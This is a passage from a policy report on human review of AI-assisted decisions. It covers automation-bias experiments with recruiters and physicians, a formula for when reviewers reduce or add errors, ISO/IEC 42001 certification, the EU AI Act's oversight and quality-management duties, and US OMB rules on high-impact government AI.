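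Later experiments gave professionals advice that the researchers knew to be flawed. The largest, by the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both gender and nationality.

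The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, using the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals were still as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair AI. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither women nor men, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

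However, the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much good advice but still absorbed some of the AI's bias. Only a few euros were at stake, and people filling a real vacancy might take more care.

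By contrast, doctors in a 2025 trial were misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group's suggestions were error-free, while the researchers had inserted clinically serious errors into some of the other group's. The group given the faulty suggestions scored about 14 percentage points lower. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the training had not made them especially wary.

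Automation bias accounts for only part of the 14-point difference, because a physician who ignored every false suggestion would still have had less help than a colleague who received correct ones. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. Still, the trial makes it hard to believe that a training course alone turns professionals into reliable checkers.

### When review reduces errors

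A reviewer can err by letting a wrong output through or by overturning a correct one. Automation bias makes the first error more common, and algorithm aversion makes the second more common. An organisation has to count both to find out whether review helps.

Let *N* be the number of outputs and *e* the share that the AI gets wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Then:

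Errors after review = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

The first term is the number of AI errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the number of new errors reviewers introduce. Without review there would be N × e errors, so review reduces the total only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Take 10,000 outputs, and reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of correct outputs:

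| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 240 | 96 | 256 |
| 1.6% | 160 | 96 | about 98 | about 162 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | about 100 | about 120 |

The same reviewers cut the first system's errors by more than a third but more than double the last system's. They review equally well in both cases, but the last system leaves them few errors to catch and almost 10,000 correct outputs that they could wrongly overturn. With these reviewers, the break-even point is an error rate of about 1.6 per cent, below which review adds more errors than it removes. As AI models improve, more systems will fall below that point, unless reviewers also become much more reluctant to overturn correct results.

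At six minutes a case, reviewing all 10,000 outputs takes 1,000 hours, or the work of nearly seven full-time people for a month. For the system with a 4 per cent error rate, that is about seven hours for each error avoided. Choosing which outputs to review greatly reduces this time. If the benefits office described earlier used these reviewers only for its 3,000 recommended denials, of which 240 were wrong, it would spend 300 hours and avoid about 116 errors, or one every two and a half hours.

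The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, and that a reviewer who corrects an error replaces it with the right answer. It also assumes a constant catch rate, although people tend to look less hard for things they seldom find, so *c* probably falls as *e* does. Finally, it gives the errors reviewers prevent the same weight as the errors they add. If each prevented error did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as each added one, review would be worthwhile even for the system in the last row. That could easily be true when a prevented error would have wrongly cut off a family's income and an added one wrongly pays out a month's benefit.

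### Measuring the catch rate

An organisation can measure *c* by planting errors. It mixes wrong AI outputs into the ordinary work, using cases whose right answers it already knows, and counts how many the reviewers correct. Someone has to track the planted cases and remove them before they affect anybody. The physician trial used the same basic method, and its registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, describes putting deliberate errors into a subset of cases.

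A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 69 per cent. For the system with a 4 per cent error rate, there would be between 220 and 296 errors after review. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would halve the uncertainty.

Measuring *f* requires a larger set of outputs known to be correct, because the rate is low. If reviewers wrongly overturn 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. For an AI with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, that range is too wide to establish whether review helps.

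The planted errors should also be about as common and as subtle as real ones. If reviewers find something wrong in every second case, they will become suspicious of everything, and their measured catch rate will be higher than in their normal work.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring. A developer may have built a system to meet a statistical measure of fairness, but EU non-discrimination law depends more on context and on judges' intuition. If a reviewer rejects the system's choice as unfair, nobody may be able to say whether the reviewer was right. Planted errors can still test whether the reviewer notices a misread qualification or a missing document.

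### What improves review

Giving reviewers more time is the obvious remedy, but none of these experiments varied the time allowed, so they cannot show how much it would help. They do suggest how long careful work takes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians with a chatbot typically spent almost nine minutes on each case. A recruiter who must check three hundred rankings in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. More time alone may not be enough. Those physicians scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for colleagues without the chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot on its own scored 16 points higher than the colleagues without it, so the physicians who had it must have disregarded much of its correct advice.

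There is better evidence for giving reviewers information from outside the system they are checking. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group scored significantly higher, but because it received both kinds of information, it is unclear which one helped. The other models may also make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and the rating would then be green for wrong advice.

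In Michigan the missing information was more basic. A weekly breakdown of wages from the employer, or a phone call to the claimant, would have exposed many of the false findings. Such inquiries take longer than rereading a file, so an agency that wants them needs enough staff to make them.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree, and disagreeing should not take much more effort than agreeing. CSG's plan for Michigan would have sent only disagreements to a manager. An organisation could instead require a short written reason for both. Some check on overrides is still sensible, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences among applicants. A second person could review a sample of each reviewer's agreements and overrides. In follow-up interviews, participants also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness,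 so formal permission to overrule a system may have little effect if managers clearly want reviewers to follow it.

The participants asked for feedback. They did not know whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The recommendation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Successful appeals and results from planted errors would be ready sources of such data.

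### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured when a system goes live may not last. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

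These were experienced doctors, and the drop came within months. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. It also measured how well doctors worked without the tool rather than how well they would correct it, though both require noticing what the tool has missed. An organisation can guard against the loss by repeating its planted-error tests and by having reviewers regularly decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. Deciding cases this way would also give practice to the people who have to take over when someone switches the system off.

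### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

Human review may be worth keeping even where it doesn't reduce errors. One reason is the right to be heard, which the Michigan litigation centred on. Someone the state accuses of fraud can reasonably expect to learn what the accusation is and to answer it before a person who can change the outcome. The claimant may also know things that aren't in any file. When the agency reversed findings because it had finally spoken to the claimant, a more accurate model using the old records would not have helped.

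People who review individual cases can also notice that a whole system is going wrong, as the Michigan employees did in 2015. The formula omits this benefit because it counts each output separately. One such warning can prevent thousands of errors if managers act on it.

Green's objection still applies. A reviewer who has no real power may reassure the public without helping the claimant, and officials can point to the reviewer whenever anyone questions the system. Review can also harm people by adding errors. In the example with a 0.5 per cent error rate, about 70 more people get a wrong result than if nobody had checked.

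An organisation can avoid some of this conflict by separating the right to be heard from routine checking. It could offer a hearing to everyone who faces a serious loss, and otherwise review only the kinds of output where its own measurements show that review helps. It could also let reviewers change a result only in the affected person's favour, so that their mistakes would cost the agency money but would not take away anyone's income. The same calculation applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions, and to the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

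## ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

An auditor can pass or fail an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which an outsider cannot do with the NIST framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this voluntary standard in December 2023. It contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. An organisation can pay an independent firm to audit that system and, if it passes, can show the certificate to customers.

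The EU AI Act's legal duties for high-risk systems will bind companies whether or not they hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard and the Act overlap considerably, but certification does not satisfy those duties. Following a separate European standard from 2026 partly satisfies them.

### Top management and internal audit

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the international text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). As in other ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

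Suppose a software company makes the applicant-ranking tool described earlier and sells it to employers. Under clause 5, the company's top management has to establish an AI policy, provide resources, and make sure staff in relevant roles have responsibilities and authorities and know what they are. It must also make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and someone, possibly the same person, responsible for reporting on the system's performance.

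Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 partly specifies who may accept a risk, which NIST leaves open. "Designated management" must approve the plan for dealing with AI risks and the acceptance of any remaining risk. The company therefore has to choose someone, though it could choose a fairly junior manager.

If the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" refers to the people who direct that part, who can be less senior than the term suggests. A bank could seek certification for its recruitment department alone, and the head of recruitment would then count as top management.

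Clause 9 adds two regular checks, at intervals the company chooses. The company must select objective and impartial internal auditors, who examine whether staff follow both the standard and the company's own rules. Top management then reviews the whole system, including the audit results, and records its decisions, so there would be a record if managers ignored a finding. If an internal auditor found that engineers had released two model updates without the required sign-off, the company would have to correct the problem, look for its cause, check for similar cases and find out whether the remedy worked.

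### The controls in Annex A

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk. A company chooses the ones it needs and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each control. Annex B gives guidance on how to carry out each one.

| Subject | What a company must do if it adopts the control | What Annex B suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Roles (A.3.2) | Define and allocate roles according to its needs | Consider a defined role for human oversight |
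| Concerns (A.3.3) | Set up a process for reporting concerns about its AI | Offer confidentiality or anonymity, give investigators real powers, protect people from reprisals |
| Impact assessment (A.5) | Assess and document effects on individuals and society | Decide whether an assessment can trigger a review or approval |
| Lifecycle (A.6) | Write a deployment plan and meet appropriate requirements before deployment | Include management sign-off in those requirements |
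| Responsible use (A.9) | Document its processes and objectives for responsible use | Have people check outputs, with authority to override them |

Impact assessment is compulsory in any case, because clauses 6 and 8 also require it. Most of the other safeguards that would make oversight effective are guidance in the right-hand column, which a company can ignore without justification. It could adopt every control in the table without giving any reviewer the power to overrule the software.

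However, auditors also check whether a company follows its own rules. If the software company's procedures let a trained reviewer overrule any ranking, an auditor can hold the company to that. Annex B also suggests that the AI policy include a process for exceptions. A company that adopts one has to be able to show who granted each exception.

### The same requirement in both texts

NIST published a crosswalk that matches its outcomes to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Govern 2.1, on documented roles and lines of communication, with several passages, including clause 5.3, on roles, responsibilities and authorities. The two are similar, but clause 5.3 requires top management to ensure that roles are assigned, while NIST does not specify who should assign them. Clause 5.3 also covers authority, so a company should be able to show an auditor what each person may decide. NIST goes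 further by calling for the roles to be clear to staff, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to communicate them. An auditor can verify communication more easily, but a company might meet that requirement by sending an email that staff don't read.

The match is weaker for human oversight. NIST pairs Govern 3.2, on separating the people who use AI from those who oversee it, mostly with guidance in Annex B. It pairs Measure 3.3, which includes appeals, with passages on information for users, outsiders' reports of harm and the communication of incidents. None of those passages requires or recommends that an organisation reconsider a decision. A company could therefore record a rejected applicant's complaint that the tool was unfair, leave the rejection in place and keep its certificate.

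### What a certificate proves

A certificate shows that an outside auditor found that an organisation's management system met the standard, within a stated scope and at the time of the audit. It does not show that any particular AI system is accurate or fair. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets rules for certifiers, requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling and to identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. An employer comparing suppliers should ask for that statement and check that the scope includes the ranking tool.

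The statement of applicability is also the auditor's main starting point, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The auditor then samples records and interviews staff. At the software company, the auditor might follow a few model updates from impact assessment through testing to final sign-off, then ask each signer what they had looked at. The auditor would probably also sample training records, reported concerns and the minutes of management reviews.

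An auditor who checks a sample of records will probably notice if staff widely ignore a procedure, but can easily miss occasional lapses. Suppose the company made 100 updates in a year and the auditor checks 10 at random. If 30 updates lacked the required approval, the auditor has only about a 2 per cent chance of missing all of them. If 5 lacked it, the chance rises to 58 per cent, even though any of those 5 could have introduced a bias.

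ISO/IEC 42006 mainly deals with the certifier's independence and competence. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, 24 hours of audit training, and recent experience auditing management systems. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the audit team as a whole must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed.

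Experienced auditors are scarce because this is what BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) calls "a new certification market". Team leaders must normally have learned under someone who has conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, information security audits can count instead. An auditor with an information security background may be very good at checking access controls but less prepared to judge whether a recruiter can realistically overrule an AI system's ranking.

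If the client withholds confidential material, such as source code or raw data, the certifier has to decide whether an adequate audit is still possible. If not, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the rules on consulting do not remove that conflict of interest.

### Human oversight under Article 14

The AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its term "provider" means the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, roughly a developer.

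Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some of the necessary measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

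Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables people to stay aware of it. Awareness alone may achieve little, as the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests. The software company could probably do more by changing its tool, for example by having recruiters record their own view of an application before they see its ranking.

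The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If one reviewer catches 60 per cent of false matches, 40 out of 100 get through. A second, equally good reviewer working independently would reduce that to 16. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, so the real figure would be between 16 and 40.

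The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Article 17 requires the provider to have a documented quality management system. According to BSI, the British standards body, the system covers design, data, risk management, testing, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and change management, among other subjects. It must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each part. In this report's terms, this framework mostly allocates responsibility. The provider does not have to name one executive who answers for the whole system.

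Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to overrule a ranking would hardly meet that description. For the recruitment tool, the main duties fall as follows:

| Task | Provider (the software company) | Deployer (the employer) |
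|---|---|---|
| Making oversight possible | Designs the tool so that recruiters can understand, override and stop it | Uses the tool as instructed and carries out the oversight measures left to it |
| Assigning people | Sets out the responsibilities of its managers and staff | Chooses recruiters with competence, training and authority, and supports them |
| Keeping records | Builds in automatic logs and writes the technical documentation | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
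| Responding to problems | Monitors the tool after sale and corrects faults | Monitors its own use, suspends the tool if it poses a serious enough risk, and tells the provider and the authorities |
| Informing people | Gives the employer instructions for use | Tells applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them |

If the employer sells the tool under its own name or substantially modifies it, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

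Neither the provider nor the employer can meet the oversight requirement alone. The provider can install an override button but cannot stop the employer from giving each recruiter three hundred applications a day, and even excellent recruiters may be unable to tell why the tool ranked someone last. The Act sets no minimum time per case or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a national authority would have to judge whether oversight was effective. Authorities will be able to fine either company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

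Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance and declares the result. No outside auditor has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. For this kind of system, voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certification can therefore involve more outside scrutiny than the Act requires, although the certifier examines the organisation rather than the tool.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

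A provider that claims its tool allows "effective" oversight would ordinarily have to prove it. A harmonised standard makes this easier. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write the standard, assesses the result, and publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence. The standard is voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance another way, but following it is usually safer.

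ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption, even though it is now a European standard. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved the ISO (2023) text without modification as EN ISO/IEC 42001 on 13 March 2026. The standard would create the presumption only if the Commission also published a reference to it under the AI Act, as it has done for a different standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, and an organisation identifies risks in relation to its own objectives. It must consider the consequences for individuals, but it chooses its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider cannot disregard such harm on the grounds that its objectives are commercial. BSI, which sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, acknowledges that the standard "does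 not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers, does have legal weight. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes its purpose as a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A draft came out on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI, which sells the standard, was already advertising it in July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", three months before the reference appeared.

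EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act in late October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The others were still in development. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight. So the software company can now follow a harmonised standard when it allocates responsibilities among its staff, but not when it designs the override that recruiters will use. Makers of general-purpose models have a code of practice instead, which creates no presumption of conformity.

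These standards strongly influence what the law means in practice, so it matters who writes them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the process was, and on 27 November asked it for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

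### The delay to the high-risk duties

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In response, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

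The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards and late preparations by national governments as reasons for the delay, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a reasonable argument for a small provider that would otherwise have had to guess what an authority would accept. But the employer's duty to appoint competent recruiters with authority depends much less on technical standards, and the delay also postpones that duty by 16 months. Until December 2027, an applicant cannot rely on Articles 14 or 26, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

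The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission had also released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The draft covers classification thresholds and the role of human oversight. Such guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

### Whether certification rewards paperwork

Critics can fairly say that ISO/IEC 42001 rewards companies for producing documents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which favours the standard, calls its documentation demands "intensive". The second benefits office described earlier could probably earn a certificate without lowering its 15 per cent error tolerance, because no clause would require it to. It would have to assess the effects on applicants, have designated managers accept the remaining risk, and audit itself regularly.

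BSI lists the benefits as defined roles at every level, a board that can see AI risks, and decisions that people can trace afterwards. ISO expects more consistent audits and greater trust. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC similarly argues that EN 18286 turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify. None of the three is neutral, because BSI sells certification, ISO sells the standards, and ANEC helped to write EN 18286. They also offer no figures on harm. There seems to be no independent study that compares, for instance, wrongful rejections at certified and uncertified employers.

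Paperwork can still be useful. In Michigan, clear records of who had decided each case would have helped the claimants and the court, since even an agency witness misread one file. Repeated outside audits also make it harder for a company to write a good procedure for the launch and then forget about it. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, which gives a company something to lose, though the people its AI affects have no say in that decision.

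Companies could make certification more demanding without any change to the standard, because auditors check each company against its own rules. The software company could commit to testing its reviewers with planted errors every three months and suspending the tool if the catch rate falls below a set figure. An auditor would then ask for the test results as well as the policy. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this, but a large customer could insist on it.

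## Government agencies in the United States and Australia

A government can order its own agencies to do what it only recommends to companies. In the United States, most such orders on AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB's AI memoranda bind nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, though intelligence agencies are exempt from the main safeguards. The memoranda create no rights for the public, so if an agency skips a required test, OMB can object, but a person turned down by the untested system cannot invoke the memorandum against the agency.

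### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB had to draw, where appropriate, on the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper. The resulting memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply its minimum practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI or stop using it.

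This made parts of a voluntary framework mandatory. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that OMB also specified which effects on people an agency must guard against, a choice that NIST leaves to each organisation. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so the article is partly an insider's account.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. On 3 April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Friedler and Selbst found more continuity than the change of president would suggest. OMB kept the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories of AI uses, and the duty to stop using noncompliant systems. M-25-21 is about a third shorter and merges the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". It dropped the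 words "equity" and "bias", the right to opt out of some AI-enabled decisions, and the duty to notify people harmed by such decisions.

M-25-21 keeps the right of appeal but weakens it by removing the duty to notify. An applicant denied by a federal agency may not know that an AI system contributed to the decision, and so may have no reason to ask whether the system was wrong.

No later memorandum appears to have replaced M-25-21, and other agencies were still interpreting it in August 2026.

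### The test for high-impact AI

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services. The output does not have to be the only basis.

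OMB lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding on loans and benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and screening applicants for federal jobs. Michigan's MiDAS was used to detect benefit fraud, but M-25-21 would probably not have covered it even if a federal agency had run it, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

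An agency can rebut the presumption fairly easily. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, but does not need the officer's agreement. The officer can reverse the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision with its reasons. The presumption is also narrow, because OMB applies it only to AI that is already a principal basis for a decision. An agency that denies its AI plays that role avoids both the presumption and the definition of high-impact AI.

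The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, used this reasoning in a memo to agencies on 27 August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that OPM concluded AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM argues that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work. An OPM official said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

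Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. An AI system that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will affect who gets the job. Yet under OPM's reading, an agency does not have to test it beforehand or monitor it for harm.

OPM has a point that human review can change the basis for a decision, but its condition is demanding. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50 files. The official's judgement may well be the main basis for those 50 decisions. The other 950 applicants are rejected because of the ranking, since nobody has reviewed their data. To meet OPM's condition for everyone, the official would have to read all 1,000 files, which would remove most of the reason for buying the tool.

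Even a careful reader may be influenced by the AI, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment with biased advice suggested. OMB allows for this in M-25-21, which states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency could test whether its reviewers judge independently of the AI, but tools that are not high-impact are exempt from the practices that would call for such a test.

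The same argument has come up in law enforcement. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), written by a staff member of the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticises the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for avoiding the high-impact label on the grounds that a person reviews the AI's output. Anex-Ries found similar reasoning in several agencies' inventories, which suggests that DHS is not unusual.

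### Who holds which power

M-25-21 is much more specific than the NIST framework about who decides. The main roles are as follows:

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Appoints the Chief AI Officer and empowers other officials to accept risks | Has to place risk acceptance at the "lowest appropriate level" |
| Chief AI Officer | Sets up the process for classifying uses, keeps the inventory, certifies pilots, grants and revokes waivers | Cannot delegate waivers to a more junior official |
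| AI governance board (large agencies only) | Coordinates AI policy, with a deputy secretary or equivalent in the chair | Has no stated vote on individual systems |
| Independent reviewer | Comments on the impact assessment before anyone accepts the risk | Works for the same agency and cannot block the system |
| Official who accepts the risk | Signs the impact assessment | Must receive the reviewer's comments but may disregard them |
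| OMB | Receives reports of waivers and can ask for evidence of compliance | Does not approve individual systems |

The signature is the most useful of these requirements because a federal agency must be able to produce a document signed by a particular person. If the system later harms people, investigators can start with that person and the reviewer's comments.

However, OMB encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for the results of the programme using the AI. This has merit because such a person understands the work and cannot blame a distant risk department. But the head of a benefits programme with a six-month backlog has strong reasons to sign. The independent reviewer can only warn against signing, and reviewers who do so often may worry about their careers.

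Chief AI Officers have a similar conflict of interest. They must "champion" their agency's AI goals and oversee its compliance with the safeguards, so the same person promotes a system and decides whether to waive its tests. In large agencies, they must be at least senior executives. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that some have dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside an unrelated job. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had an acting Chief AI Officer when it issued its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025).

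The governance board could balance some of these pressures, because it includes officials responsible for law, privacy and civil rights. M-24-10 required the full board to meet at least twice a year, but M-25-21 sets no minimum.

### The seven minimum practices

If the benefits office described earlier belonged to a federal agency, OMB would presume that its system is high-impact because the system recommends whether to grant or deny benefits. The office would then have to follow seven practices.

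Two of them come before deployment. The office has to test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the supplier keeps its model secret, the office can query the system, or send the supplier test cases and get the results back. The office would be wise to withhold the correct answers, since a supplier that has them can tune its model to the test.

The office must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs, effects on people's rights and reassessment schedule, along with the independent reviewer's findings and the signature. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. This is demanding because the office would need to know how often its caseworkers make mistakes without the system. A system with an error rate of 4 per cent is an improvement if caseworkers get 7 per cent of cases wrong, but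 not if they get 2 per cent wrong.

The other five practices continue while the system is in use:

- The office monitors performance and harm, with periodic human review where feasible.
- It trains and assesses the staff who operate the system.
- It provides suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- It gives people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
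- It lets staff and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and uses it.

Some of the qualifications are sensible. OMB's example is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act too quickly to wait for a person's approval. But an agency can also use "when appropriate" as an easy excuse for having no appeal process, and OMB does not define when an appeal would be inappropriate.

OMB sets no maximum error rate or minimum catch rate, so even the second, laxer benefits office could comply. An agency does not have to publish its impact assessment, and the public sees a much shorter inventory entry.

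Several AI tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) help doctors review medical examinations, including colonoscopies. Under M-25-21, the VA must watch for declines in the AI's performance, but it has no explicit duty to check whether doctors are becoming worse at finding growths without the tool, as the Polish study suggests they might.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the minimum practices. Agencies must safely stop any use that does not follow them. M-24-10 allowed extensions of its deadline, but M-25-21 has no procedure for granting them.

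The main alternative is a waiver. A Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a specific system after a written risk assessment shows that following it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

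Increased risk will seldom justify a waiver, though it could in an emergency where testing would delay a system that saves lives. "Unacceptable impediment" is a broader ground and depends mostly on what the officer will accept. Agencies have interpreted the procedure differently. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Langevin found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, sends requests to a board of senior leaders as well as to its Chief AI Officer. The Labor Department expected to grant no waivers. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still writing its procedure, and FedScoop reports that it cited funding and staffing pressures.

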